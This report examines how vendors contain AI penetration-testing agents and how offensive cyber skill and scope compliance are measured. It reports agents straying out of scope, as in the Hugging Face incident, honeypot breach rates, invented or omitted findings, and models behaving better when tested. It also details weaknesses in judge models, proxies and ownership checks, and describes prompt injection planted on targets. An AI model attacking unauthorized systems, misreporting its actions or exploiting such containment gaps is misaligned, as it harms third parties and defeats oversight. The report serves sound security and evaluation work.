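OpenAI leaves customers of its cyber models to build much of the containment themselves, but other companies sell finished testing agents with containment included. One is XBOW, whose agents attack a customer's web applications and report the flaws they find. XBOW and its competitors AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Aikido and Picus have published a good deal about keeping their agents within a customer's limits. Most of it is the sellers' own account, written to reassure buyers.

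### Setting up a test

XBOW's *Enterprise quick start* divides the work among several of the customer's staff. An administrator adds the application, a colleague configures the test, and developers can then run it as often as they need. Staff who watch the live website can be given the Monitor role, which lets them pause a running test in an emergency but not start or resume one.

The customer supplies the application's address, and a test account if the application needs a login. XBOW recommends an account with an ordinary user's permissions, to limit the agents to what such a user could do. This limit holds only if the application enforces its permissions, which is one of the things the customer wants to test.

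XBOW also asks customers to let its agents through their web application firewall, a filter that many websites use to block traffic resembling an attack. Preferably, the customer sets the firewall to accept requests carrying a secret label that only XBOW uses. The test therefore finds flaws in the application but does not show whether the firewall would have stopped a real intruder from using them.

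XBOW then explores the site to find which domains it uses. A domain is a named internet address such as example.com, and a web application may load its fonts, login page and payment form from several. XBOW proposes one of three labels for each domain. Agents may attack Attackable domains. They may load pages from Allow Visit domains, such as an outside login service, but not attack them. They may not contact Blocked domains, and XBOW treats every unlisted domain as blocked. The customer can change the labels until the test starts, after which neither the customer nor the agents can.

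The customer needs to read the proposed list carefully, because XBOW's instructions are inconsistent about the starting label for subdomains such as billing.example.com. *Run assessment* lists it as Attackable, while *Checking configurations before assessment* lists it as Allow Visit. Another firm may run the server behind a subdomain, so a customer who accepts the list unread could end up attacking that firm.

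The customer can exclude individual pages within an attackable domain. XBOW automatically prevents attacks on pages for logging in and out, changing a password and deleting an account, because these could lock or destroy the test account and interrupt the test. XBOW's *Protected URLs* leaves it to the customer to block payments, direct writes to a live database and irreversible business processes. If a shop forgets to exclude its refund page, any protection for that page depends on the other limits that apply during the test.

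The customer also chooses how far the agents may go after finding a serious flaw. With XBOW's "impact demonstration" switched off, they only confirm that the flaw exists. At the default level, Moderate, they also investigate what an attacker could do with it. At the Deep level, they use the flaw as an entry point, and may use captured passwords to log in to other services and move to neighbouring systems. XBOW tells customers to choose Deep only if they have explicit authorization for activity across systems.

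A separate setting limits changes that outlast the test. Its Permissive level allows some, such as altered application settings, though XBOW says that agents will never delete or update database records. XBOW recommends the stricter Standard level for any system that the customer cannot restore. The customer can also cap requests per second. There is no cap by default, but XBOW suggests starting at 250.

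### Proof that the customer owns the target

AWS gives the customer a unique code to publish before a test can begin. As AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* explains, the customer can put the code in a file on the web server or in the domain's records in DNS, the public directory that translates domain names into numerical addresses. AWS then looks for the code, which an outsider normally could not have put there. Aikido's *Domain verification* describes much the same procedure. According to the IETF, which develops internet standards, the authorities that issue certificates for secure websites also ask applicants to prove control of their domains.

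These checks show that a customer controls a domain, but not that the customer has permission to attack it, a problem that the Argus Red launch post raised. AWS's procedure leaves more room for error by treating every subdomain of a verified domain as verified, whoever runs it. For sites on a private network, AWS offers a check that the domain name resolves to a private IP address. It makes customers responsible for having permission to test every system they may affect.

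An ownership check can also exclude people who have permission, such as a consultant who can't edit a client's DNS records. AWS lets these customers ask its support staff for manual approval and explain why they are authorized.

Before a test starts, XBOW checks whether it can reach the site, whether the login works, whether the account can have several sessions open at once, and which domains the site uses. These checks do not include proof of ownership, and a working login shows only that the customer has an account on the site. XBOW's *Terms and Conditions* instead require customers to obey the law, forbid use on behalf of third parties, and let XBOW suspend anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. XBOW may also examine customers in other ways, for example when it signs a contract with a large company.

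Bug bounties may be one reason for leaving out an ownership check. In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to attack its systems and pays for the flaws they report. XBOW's instructions provide for such tests. A bug hunter has the company's permission to test but does not control its domain.

Picus's agent runs inside a company's network, on software the customer has already installed, so the customer evidently controls some of the machines. The customer approves the scope and the attack techniques before a test, according to *Picus puts AI agents on the offensive with autonomous pentesting*, Help Net Security's report on the product's launch. The report does not mention proof of ownership, and installing software on one machine would not prove permission to attack the others it can reach.

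### From a proposed action to a request

When the test starts, XBOW launches attack agents in waves. According to XBOW's *Engineering the Impossible*, each agent is a language-model process that works for a short time, probes the target and reports back. XBOW vets the reports before adding them to a shared record of which pages the agents have covered and where the threats lie, so one agent can be wrong without misleading all the others.

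Aikido plans each test in a central system that also holds the sensitive data, and runs the attack tools in a separate environment. Shah explains in *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design* that this environment has no access to the central system's secrets, so a misbehaving agent should not be able to use them.

XBOW instructs every agent to stay in scope, avoid destructive actions, keep customer data private, and stop once it has confirmed a flaw, unless the customer has asked for more. XBOW does not rely on these instructions. It argues that when laboratories' models reached outside systems during tests in several 2026 incidents, the models acted on what the network allowed and disregarded their instructions about the network.

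Before running a command, XBOW has a second language model judge whether it is safe. The risks XBOW lists include destructive operations, changes to accounts, out-of-scope activity, evasion of controls and sending data to outsiders. The customer can add restrictions in ordinary language, such as an area to avoid. The second model receives the command without the agent's justification, so if the agent has wrongly treated a stranger's server as part of the exercise, its reasoning for attacking that server cannot influence the second model's judgment.

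XBOW's blog claims that an attack agent cannot convince or bypass this second model. The company's manual is more cautious and describes further checks for when the second model misjudges a command. This is likely to happen sometimes, because permitted and forbidden commands can look almost alike in penetration testing. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026), a survey of threats to these systems, argues that this similarity greatly weakens defences that examine a model's inputs and outputs. A judging model may also know too little about the customer's business to recognise that submitting an ordinary-looking form might send a message to thousands of people.

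XBOW also checks each command against fixed rules that prohibit known malicious patterns and destructive actions. The same command always gets the same result, whatever the agent's reasoning. But the rules can only match patterns that somebody thought to list, and the list is unlikely to include a harmful effect specific to one application. If an agent keeps proposing commands that XBOW's checks reject, XBOW shuts it down.

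After a command passes these checks, XBOW routes any outgoing traffic through a proxy, a relay it controls, which blocks lookups of any domain outside the customer's list. According to XBOW, agents cannot connect to a domain they cannot look up. The proxy also limits the rate of requests and records them.

The network limit doesn't depend on a model's judgement, which makes it the strongest of these measures against an agent that strays outside the agreed targets. But it enforces the customer's list, so if a customer marks another company's domain as Attackable by mistake, the proxy will let the attack through.

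A domain lookup also cannot distinguish a visit from an attack, so XBOW relies on the second model to do this for Allow Visit domains. Aikido has a similar arrangement called a soft boundary, where agents can reach a login portal, for example, but have instructions not to attack it. An outside company that provides a customer's login page therefore has weaker protection than a company whose site the application never uses.

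### Showing a flaw without doing damage

SQL injection is a common flaw in which a website's database runs part of the text sent by a visitor as a command. A tester could prove the flaw exists by deleting a table, but the customer would lose the records in it.

XBOW's agents check whether a database will run their instructions by telling it to pause. Suppose a page usually responds in a fifth of a second. If an agent sends a request with an instruction to pause for five seconds, and the response takes slightly more than five, this suggests that the database ran the instruction. The test changes no records, and XBOW says the pause delays only the agent's own request.

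A delay is weaker evidence than a deletion because a busy server can also answer late, so a tester would want to rule that out before reporting the flaw. The delay also does not show which records an intruder could read. AWS has its agent retrieve the database's version number, which exposes no customer data but shows that an attacker can get information out.

A canary token can give firmer proof. The customer plants a unique string in the system, and the agent proves the flaw by retrieving it, as in a capture-the-flag task. XBOW recommends canary tokens for flaws in business logic, where it can be unclear whether odd behaviour is a fault.

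A harmless proof lets the agents demonstrate a flaw safely, but they have to find the flaw first. The search can take many requests, and any of them might cause a change that neither the vendor nor the customer foresaw.

AWS also says it checks the findings that the agent reports. For some kinds of flaw, a program can check the result by a fixed rule. For the rest, AWS independently repeats the agent's steps to see whether the result recurs. It hides unverified findings by default and reports those in which it has high or medium confidence. This should catch many invented results, which made the first CyberStrike model useless. The problem extends beyond hobbyists' models. T Y and Nath cite research suggesting that some reported successes of AI testing agents were hallucinated.

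### Pauses and records

XBOW monitors the target during the test. Fixed rules pause the test if the site stops responding, the test account gets locked, or a firewall starts blocking the agents, and the agents have no part in that decision. XBOW resumes the test automatically if it can confirm that the site has recovered, but a person has to fix other problems. A pause limits damage that is already visible, but it would not help with a changed price or a false order on a site that otherwise keeps working.

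AWS customers cannot see a plan beforehand because the agent decides what to do as it explores, but they can watch the logs and stop the test if it goes in an unwanted direction. Most AWS tests finish within 16 hours, so somebody would have to watch through the night to catch every problem early.

At the end of an XBOW test, the customer gets a report of the findings. XBOW also provides a log of every request, with its time, destination and response code, and a record of the commands each agent ran and the reasons it gave for running them. These records help the customer find out what happened and what needs repair, but they do not prevent harm. The request log is better evidence than the agent's reasons, because a language model's explanation may not match what led to its action.

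### Tests on live systems

The four companies differ most on whether customers should let an agent attack a system that real people are using.

| Vendor | Proof of ownership | Live systems | What the customer can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | Not among the pre-launch checks | Accepts them, with Moderate as the usual level | Scope, protected pages, request rate, hours, impact level |
| AWS | Code in DNS or on the web server; private-address check | Advises against them | Scope and types of flaw, but not the request rate |
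| Aikido | Code in DNS or on the web server | Excludes them unless the customer adds them | Scope, including domains to visit but not attack |
| Picus | Not mentioned at launch | Designed for them | Scope, techniques, three levels of intensity |

AWS recommends testing a pre-production copy of the application because a test may have effects that are hard to foresee, even within its limits. Aikido warns the customer if a target looks like a live system and requires a review before testing one. Testing a copy protects the customer's business, but the copy may differ from the live system, so the test may miss flaws that exist only there.

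Picus argues that companies need continuous tests of the systems they actually use. Where a customer needs predictable behaviour on a system, Picus can replace the agent's own choices with a library of techniques it has already tested. It applies fixed rules against destructive actions at all three levels of intensity. According to Help Net Security, even the lowest level can reveal a complete route to an important system, so a customer can start there and increase the intensity later.

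### Hostile text on the target

Web pages, error messages and documents on the target can carry prompt injections, text written to manipulate the agent that reads it. T Y and Nath consider manipulation through what an agent reads the most realistic threat to deployed testing agents. They warn that it can make an agent run unsafe commands, leak information or report misleading findings. If the agent stores false information it has read, that information can affect its later work. In a group of agents, it can also spread from one to another.

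T Y and Nath rated 20 research systems for their exposure to six classes of attack. For manipulation during use, which includes hostile text, they rated 15 systems highly exposed and the other five moderately exposed. They gave xOffense, the tuned Qwen model and harness from 2025, the highest exposure rating in all six classes. T Y and Nath based the ratings on published designs and did not attack the systems, so the ratings show where a design lacks a defence but not how often an attack would succeed. None of the four commercial products was among the 20.

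Aikido's main defence is a network that blocks its agents from connecting to unapproved domains. If hostile text led an agent to try to leak a customer's source code, the agent should be unable to send it outside the approved domains. This is a better defence than asking the model to recognize hostile text, because it should work even when the model fails to do so. It does not prevent a misled agent from damaging the target or leaving a real flaw out of its report.

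Shah says Aikido's agents process only what is inside the application under test, which keeps out hostile text from the rest of the internet. But an attacker could still plant instructions in the application itself, as Shah acknowledges, and many applications display text from their users. Customers can reduce the risk by testing a copy of the application with no outside users and no real data.

Vendors can also limit how far a manipulated agent's influence spreads. Aikido runs every agent in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that cannot affect the others. XBOW gives agents separate user accounts within a shared environment, which is usually weaker separation. XBOW also vets agents' reports, which may help, although the company presents this mainly as protection against ordinary mistakes.

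### What outsiders have checked

XBOW says it complies with SOC 2, a standard under which outside auditors examine a company's controls for security and other matters. It does not say whether the audits covered the proxy or the model that judges commands. XBOW's record on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, is outside evidence that it is skilled at finding flaws, but little evidence that its agents stay in scope.

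None of the four companies supports its description with an outside test of whether the limits hold, so buyers can compare the designs but not how often the limits fail. T Y and Nath report that existing benchmarks do not fully evaluate the defences of testing agents, and they call for standard attack tests and common methods of recording who authorized what.

Aikido describes one case from its own operations in which an agent followed an application's normal behaviour towards a live system outside the scope, and the network limit blocked the request. The company presents this as proof that its limits work, but one case cannot show how often agents try to leave the scope or whether any have succeeded. Aikido's head of AI penetration testing, Phillippe Dourassov, told Shah that about 5% of agents "aren't always sensible". He gave no measurements, but at that rate a test with 250 agents, a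 number Shah mentions, would include about a dozen that need the limits to restrain them.

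## How attack skill is measured

A testing agent that stays within its limits is still of little use if it attacks badly. Evidence of attack skill comes from capture-the-flag tasks, benchmarks that require a working exploit, simulated company networks, and flaws that agents have found in real software. A model can do very well on one and poorly on another, because each leaves out part of what an attacker has to do.

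### Capture-the-flag tasks

Scores on capture-the-flag tasks have risen quickly. Irregular, a company that tests models for large laboratories, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that capture-the-flag scores rose in three months from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

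The player in a capture-the-flag exercise knows that a flag exists and that somebody has solved the task before. Easy tasks may also need only one step. In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box held a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy tasks, but humans did far better on the final tasks, which took several steps, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

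Solving a practice machine doesn't prove that an agent worked out the attack for itself if the solution has been published. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of penetration-testing agents, used three practice machines with public walkthroughs and warns that models may have seen the walkthroughs in training.

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only when the agent gained working control of a server, rather than when it captured a flag. They set up 300 servers, ten for each of 30 publicly documented vulnerabilities. Each server also ran one or three services with no known flaws. The agent received the server's address and three standard tools, and had to find the vulnerable service itself.

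Across 19 models, success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rate, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. The harmless services distracted the agents very little, since the average success rate was only about 7% higher with one harmless service than with three.

These rates overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because a server counted as taken if any of three attempts worked. The test also required little exploit writing, because the tools included Metasploit, which comes with ready-made exploits. Gemini used one of them on a flaw that became public only after the model's training data ended. An agent could therefore succeed by recognizing the weak service and choosing the right exploit. That works against unpatched servers, but not against a flaw with no published exploit.

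### Turning a flaw into an exploit

CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce a known bug, which is an early step in writing an exploit. Reproducing the bug makes the program misbehave but does not yet give an attacker control of it. The best models now usually succeed at this step. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

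*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent, given an input that triggers a bug, can build an exploit that runs code without permission. The 898 cases come from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel, and 185 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

Each target contains a flag that the agent can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. A judging agent then reads the record of the attempt and checks whether the exploit used the given flaw rather than an easier one. Two models served as judges. On 58 attempts that people had also labelled, one model matched the human labels every time and the other differed twice.

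In the first results, from May 2026, agents had two hours and one attempt per case. Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences such as memory address randomization, then repeated the successful attacks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes using the given flaw | Successes that survived the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
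| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Three other models solved 12 cases or fewer, and none of their exploits worked against the defences. Ordinary protections stopped most of the attacks, but some from the two strongest models still succeeded.

The official score counts only exploits of the given flaw, which suits an owner who wants to know how dangerous a particular bug is. An intruder would not care which flaw worked, so the number of flags captured is the better measure of how often a model could get in by any means. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags by another route and GPT-5.5 captured 90, often after noticing a more useful flaw near the given one.

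The score also depends on the time limit and on how often the model refuses. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well past the second hour, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. The team had vetted access, which removed the providers' filters, but GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks, and refusals count as failures. Some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

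By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting much higher scores. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian news report, gives 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These figures are not on the same scale as those from May, when Mythos Preview's 157 successes were 17.5% of the cases. GPT-5.5, for example, solved 13.4% of the cases in the original study, but Neowin reports about 26% for it.

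Some of OpenAI's own figures are also inconsistent. Neowin reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which is higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber's later score, although OpenAI said in August that the newer model was better at the test. OpenAI had probably rebuilt the test in more isolated environments by then, which would explain the discrepancy. Scores can be reliably compared only within one version of the test.

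ExploitBench is harder in some ways, because it requires a full exploit of a V8 flaw with more of the browser's defences on and less information about the flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 100% for the model. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces a table in which Astra scored only 39.0% on a version labelled June–August 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. The models may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. Either way, a perfect score on the original set does not mean that Astra can exploit any V8 flaw.

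### Simulated networks

An intruder who controls one machine usually wants to reach others, which means keeping track of stolen passwords, open sessions and routes through the network. Researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that AI agents often fail at this. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* that agents relied on outdated information or attached a password to the wrong account. They also took plausible output as proof that an action had worked, and passed the mistake on to other agents.

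An agent can succeed at separate stages of an attack without completing the whole attack. On PentestEval, one benchmark in the review, the end-to-end success rate was 31%. The researchers recommend recording where each password came from and where the agent may try it, and having something other than the acting model check whether an action succeeded.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One earlier range, The Last Ones, contains a planned 32-step attack across about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

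AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that two did. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, and AISI did not deliberately build in a way to break through it. Its accounts and machines are split into corporate, management and research networks. Protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and a separate workstation for administrators.

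The models started with a network connection but no passwords. They had to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research network.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

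Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes how the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The runs are also the best evidence that the newest models can sustain a long attack, which the agents in the review often failed to do. Astra came out in September 2026, so few of the 111 studies can have included it.

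The most serious caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI said the models began from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The results therefore show only what the models can do once inside a network.

Nobody was watching the network. A real security team would have had hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and disconnect the machine it was using. AISI also switched off one group of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and disabled the models' safeguards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

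Some of the omissions could make the test understate the risk. AISI considers the results a minimum, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

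### Two meanings of "hardened"

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The targets were different from those behind the Zero Energy result, which may be why the two results seem to contradict each other.

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark tests agents against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, including phones and databases. According to *FrontierCyber*, the systems keep the defences that make them hard to attack in practice. The agent gets an objective but no hint about where to look, and it may have to discover a new vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any challenge in Elite, the hardest group.

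Zero Energy's defences lie mainly in how AISI arranged and configured the network. An agent inside it can look for a weakness in any machine, account or connection and combine small weaknesses into a route through the network. On FrontierCyber, the agent may have to defeat a single product that its maker has spent years strengthening. For example, Astra exploited a new flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. A complete attack with the sandbox on would have needed a second flaw.

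The limits of Astra's abilities are still unclear. noze quotes an expert assessment that Astra, without its public safeguards, could run its own code "in hardened browsers" by exploiting unknown vulnerabilities. Irregular and these experts may not mean the same thing by "hardened". Irregular's assessment does not cover GPT-6 Cyber, which might get further.

Irregular also measured how well the models evade detection, which Zero Energy left out. Astra succeeded on these tasks 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Astra's large advantage over Sol in breaking into systems therefore doesn't mean it would be harder for a security team to catch.

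### Flaws in real software

An agent that finds a new flaw in a product people use cannot have memorized the solution, and the product's maker can independently confirm the flaw. Mozilla confirmed the 81 Firefox flaws that OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber. These flaws are especially good evidence of progress because Firefox's developers had already searched the code with several generations of AI models. Mozilla has since released fixes for many of the flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

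A list of findings doesn't show how many programs the agent searched without success, how much computing it used or how much people helped. It is also biased towards the products the company chose to examine.

XBOW has the best-known record among commercial testing agents. Writing for the company, Ziegler (2026) says in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* that its agents have submitted more than 1,060 vulnerabilities through HackerOne and reached first place in its global ranking. People reviewed the reports before submission but did not help find or exploit the flaws. The ranking suggests that companies accepted many of the reports, but Ziegler does not say how many, or how serious the flaws were.

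Ziegler also describes a 48-step attack in which XBOW's agents turned a minor flaw into access to a protected file. He uses it as one of several examples to dispute the International AI Safety Report's view of how far AI can carry out long attacks alone. He concedes that XBOW works within an agreed scope and does not carry out a whole intrusion, which would include moving through a network and stealing data.

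XBOW claims that in 2024 its system matched a senior human tester's 40-hour assessment in 28 minutes, about 86 times as fast. But XBOW made the comparison itself, with only one tester, and measuring elapsed time favours a system that can run many agents at once. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that XBOW's reported success rate of up to 84.62% also comes from its own benchmarks.

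### Whether specialization adds skill

In August, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol, the general model it was built from, and got mixed results. OpenAI removed its filters from Sol in at least two of the four tests.

| Test | Better model |
|---|---|
| Turning known flaws into exploits (ExploitGym) | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding new flaws and judging their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding flaws and writing reports on them | Sol |
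| Building full V8 exploits (ExploitBench, 300 turns) | Sol |

OpenAI thinks the specialist lost points on reports because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed ones. That is a fault in a penetration tester, whose customer needs a report to act on, but it does not show that the model was worse at finding flaws. On ExploitBench, Sol got further within 300 turns because it used fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

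OpenAI's later figures allow an estimate of the specialist's lead on ExploitGym. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, about 1.8 points above the 30.3% that noze's table lists for Sol. The next specialist, GPT-6 Cyber, led Astra by 6.1 points. Astra, a general model like Sol, scored 12.1 points higher than Sol and about 10 points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber. On this test, the new general model brought a larger improvement than either round of cyber training.

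Some of the specialists' advantage could come from refusing less often. But OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks even where Astra did not refuse, so the training probably added skill. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a new test of web applications, while Astra found 32%. GPT-6 Cyber also exploited 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for Sol, but that gap doesn't show the effect of specialization alone, because the newer GPT-6 Cyber also had a stronger base model.

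Luo and colleagues' results also suggest that attack success is related to general ability. Among the models with a score on LiveBench, a test of general skills, those with higher scores tended to succeed on more of the 300 servers. The correlation was 0.89 on servers with one harmless service and 0.83 on those with three, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Developers can also specialize the harness. Ziegler argues that a system's architecture matters as much as its model. XBOW's short-lived agents each start afresh on one narrow task, so they cannot inherit an earlier agent's confusion. This should reduce the failures described in the 111-study review.

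Independent research supports the idea that harnesses matter. Incalmo, a research system from Carnegie Mellon University, reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best alternative reached them in 3. Security Boulevard's *And Now, LLMs Don’t Need Human Intervention* (2025) explains that the researchers had the model choose high-level actions for other agents to carry out, instead of writing raw commands itself. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) cites another benchmark, CAIBench, in which the pairing of model and harness changed results by a factor of up to 2.6.

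The model still matters a great deal to the performance of XBOW's system. Ziegler writes that switching to GPT-5 alone more than doubled that performance, and that Claude Opus 4.6 improved it again. A customer therefore cannot judge a testing product by its model's benchmark score, and the product's past results may no longer apply once the vendor changes the model.

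## Whether the agents stay within their authorization: tests and incidents

An agent can find every flaw its customer wanted found and still break into a third party's server. Its refusal rate does not indicate how likely this is. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, so a low refusal rate is the intended result.

Refusal rates also don't measure whether an agent stays within its authorization, because they cover only its response to the opening request. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test in which OpenAI had asked them to attack other targets. Refusing that request would only have spoiled the test. The harm came many steps later, when the models turned to a target that nobody had given them.

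### What to count instead of refusals

A tester can count the runs in which an agent takes at least one out-of-scope action. This count is informative only if the agent can reach forbidden systems and would find them useful, since an agent with no reason to leave the scope will look obedient. The count should include attempts that the harness blocks, because they are evidence about the model, while completed breaches also depend on the harness.

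An agent can also do needless damage within its authorized scope. For example, it might delete a database table to prove a flaw when a harmless proof, such as XBOW's timed pause, would be enough. The tester can compare the system before and after the run, list any lost records, locked accounts, downtime and leftover programs, and check whether a less harmful proof was available.

To check whether an agent reports truthfully, the tester compares its final report with the log of its commands. Some agents invent findings, as the first CyberStrike model did. An agent might also omit actions it took. If it enters a stranger's server and doesn't report it, the customer cannot warn the stranger or help undo any changes the agent made.

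Doubtful claims of permission are harder to test. The tester could repeat one task and vary only the evidence that the owner agreed to it. A good agent would start work if given a letter that names the right servers, but check with a person if the letter names another company's servers. It would also ignore a web page on the target claiming that a neighbouring server is in scope. Rejecting valid permission matters as well as accepting false claims, because a model that distrusts every claim can't be fooled but is useless to honest testers. Campbell and colleagues found that general models already refused defenders more often when the defenders mentioned their authorization.

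All these counts need to be reported with the share of tasks completed, because an agent that does nothing stays in scope, causes no damage and has no actions to lie about.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides some evidence on damage and manipulation, though for a general model. It reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data, make unauthorized transactions or get around controls in realistic browsing and office settings. In another test, the model's resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A false note about scope planted on a target would be an attack of that kind. But a model that behaves carefully as an office assistant may behave differently when told to break in.

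### OpenAI's honeypot test

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as trained to find exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". The main published evidence for this is the ExploitGym Honeypot test. It gives a model a target to exploit and surrounds that target with honeypots, which are decoys that attract intruders. Here the decoys are services that are easy to compromise but out of scope. Some of the tasks may be very hard or impossible, so attacking a decoy can look like the only way to make progress.

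In OpenAI's tests, reported by ETV Bharat, GPT-6 Cyber exploited an out-of-scope service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Neither model had the safety instructions that OpenAI supplies in deployment. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope in every run.

The improvement is large, but OpenAI had prepared the model for a very similar scenario. The Insider reports that OpenAI modelled the test on the Hugging Face incident, and The Vanguard USA reports that training for GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation of it. Training against a known failure is sensible, and it would be alarming if the model repeated that failure. But the result is much weaker evidence that the model would resist temptations the training did not cover.

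Six days after publishing the system card for Astra, GPT-6 Cyber's base model, OpenAI revised it to explain how the honeypot test relates to Astra's training. The revision also acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better as a result. According to The Insider, this still worries OpenAI, which tries to make its tests resemble real conditions.

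OpenAI had already reported very different rates on the honeypot test for two general models, 48.2% for Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol, had a rate of 5.51%. This is weak evidence that cyber training made the model more obedient, because OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September and may not have run Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber under the same conditions.

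Newer general models have not always followed their instructions more closely than older ones. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 rarely went beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, but did so more often than GPT-5.5. Astra reversed this trend, receiving about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

### What 0.07% means over many runs

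A small chance of a breach in one run can become a large chance over many. Let p be the probability that a run includes an out-of-scope action. The probability that one run stays clean is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-6 Cyber, p is 0.0007. Over 100 runs this gives 1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰, or about 7%. The table shows the same calculation for both models.

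| Number of runs | GPT-6 Cyber (p = 0.07%) | GPT-5.6-Cyber (p = 5.51%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 43% |
| 100 | 7% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 50% | Almost 100% |

A company that ran GPT-5.6-Cyber a dozen times would therefore have about an even chance of a breach. With GPT-6 Cyber, it would need nearly 1,000 runs to reach the same chance. That is a gain for a small consultancy, but a testing product can launch hundreds of agents in one job. If each of the 250 agents in the Aikido example counted as a run, the chance of at least one attempted breach per job would be about 16%.

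These figures assume that each agent behaves independently. Agents that share a model, a brief and a target may fail for the same reason, and they may also communicate. On average, 0.7 in every 1,000 runs would still include a breach, but more batches might contain none while an occasional batch contained hundreds, which is roughly what happened at Hugging Face.

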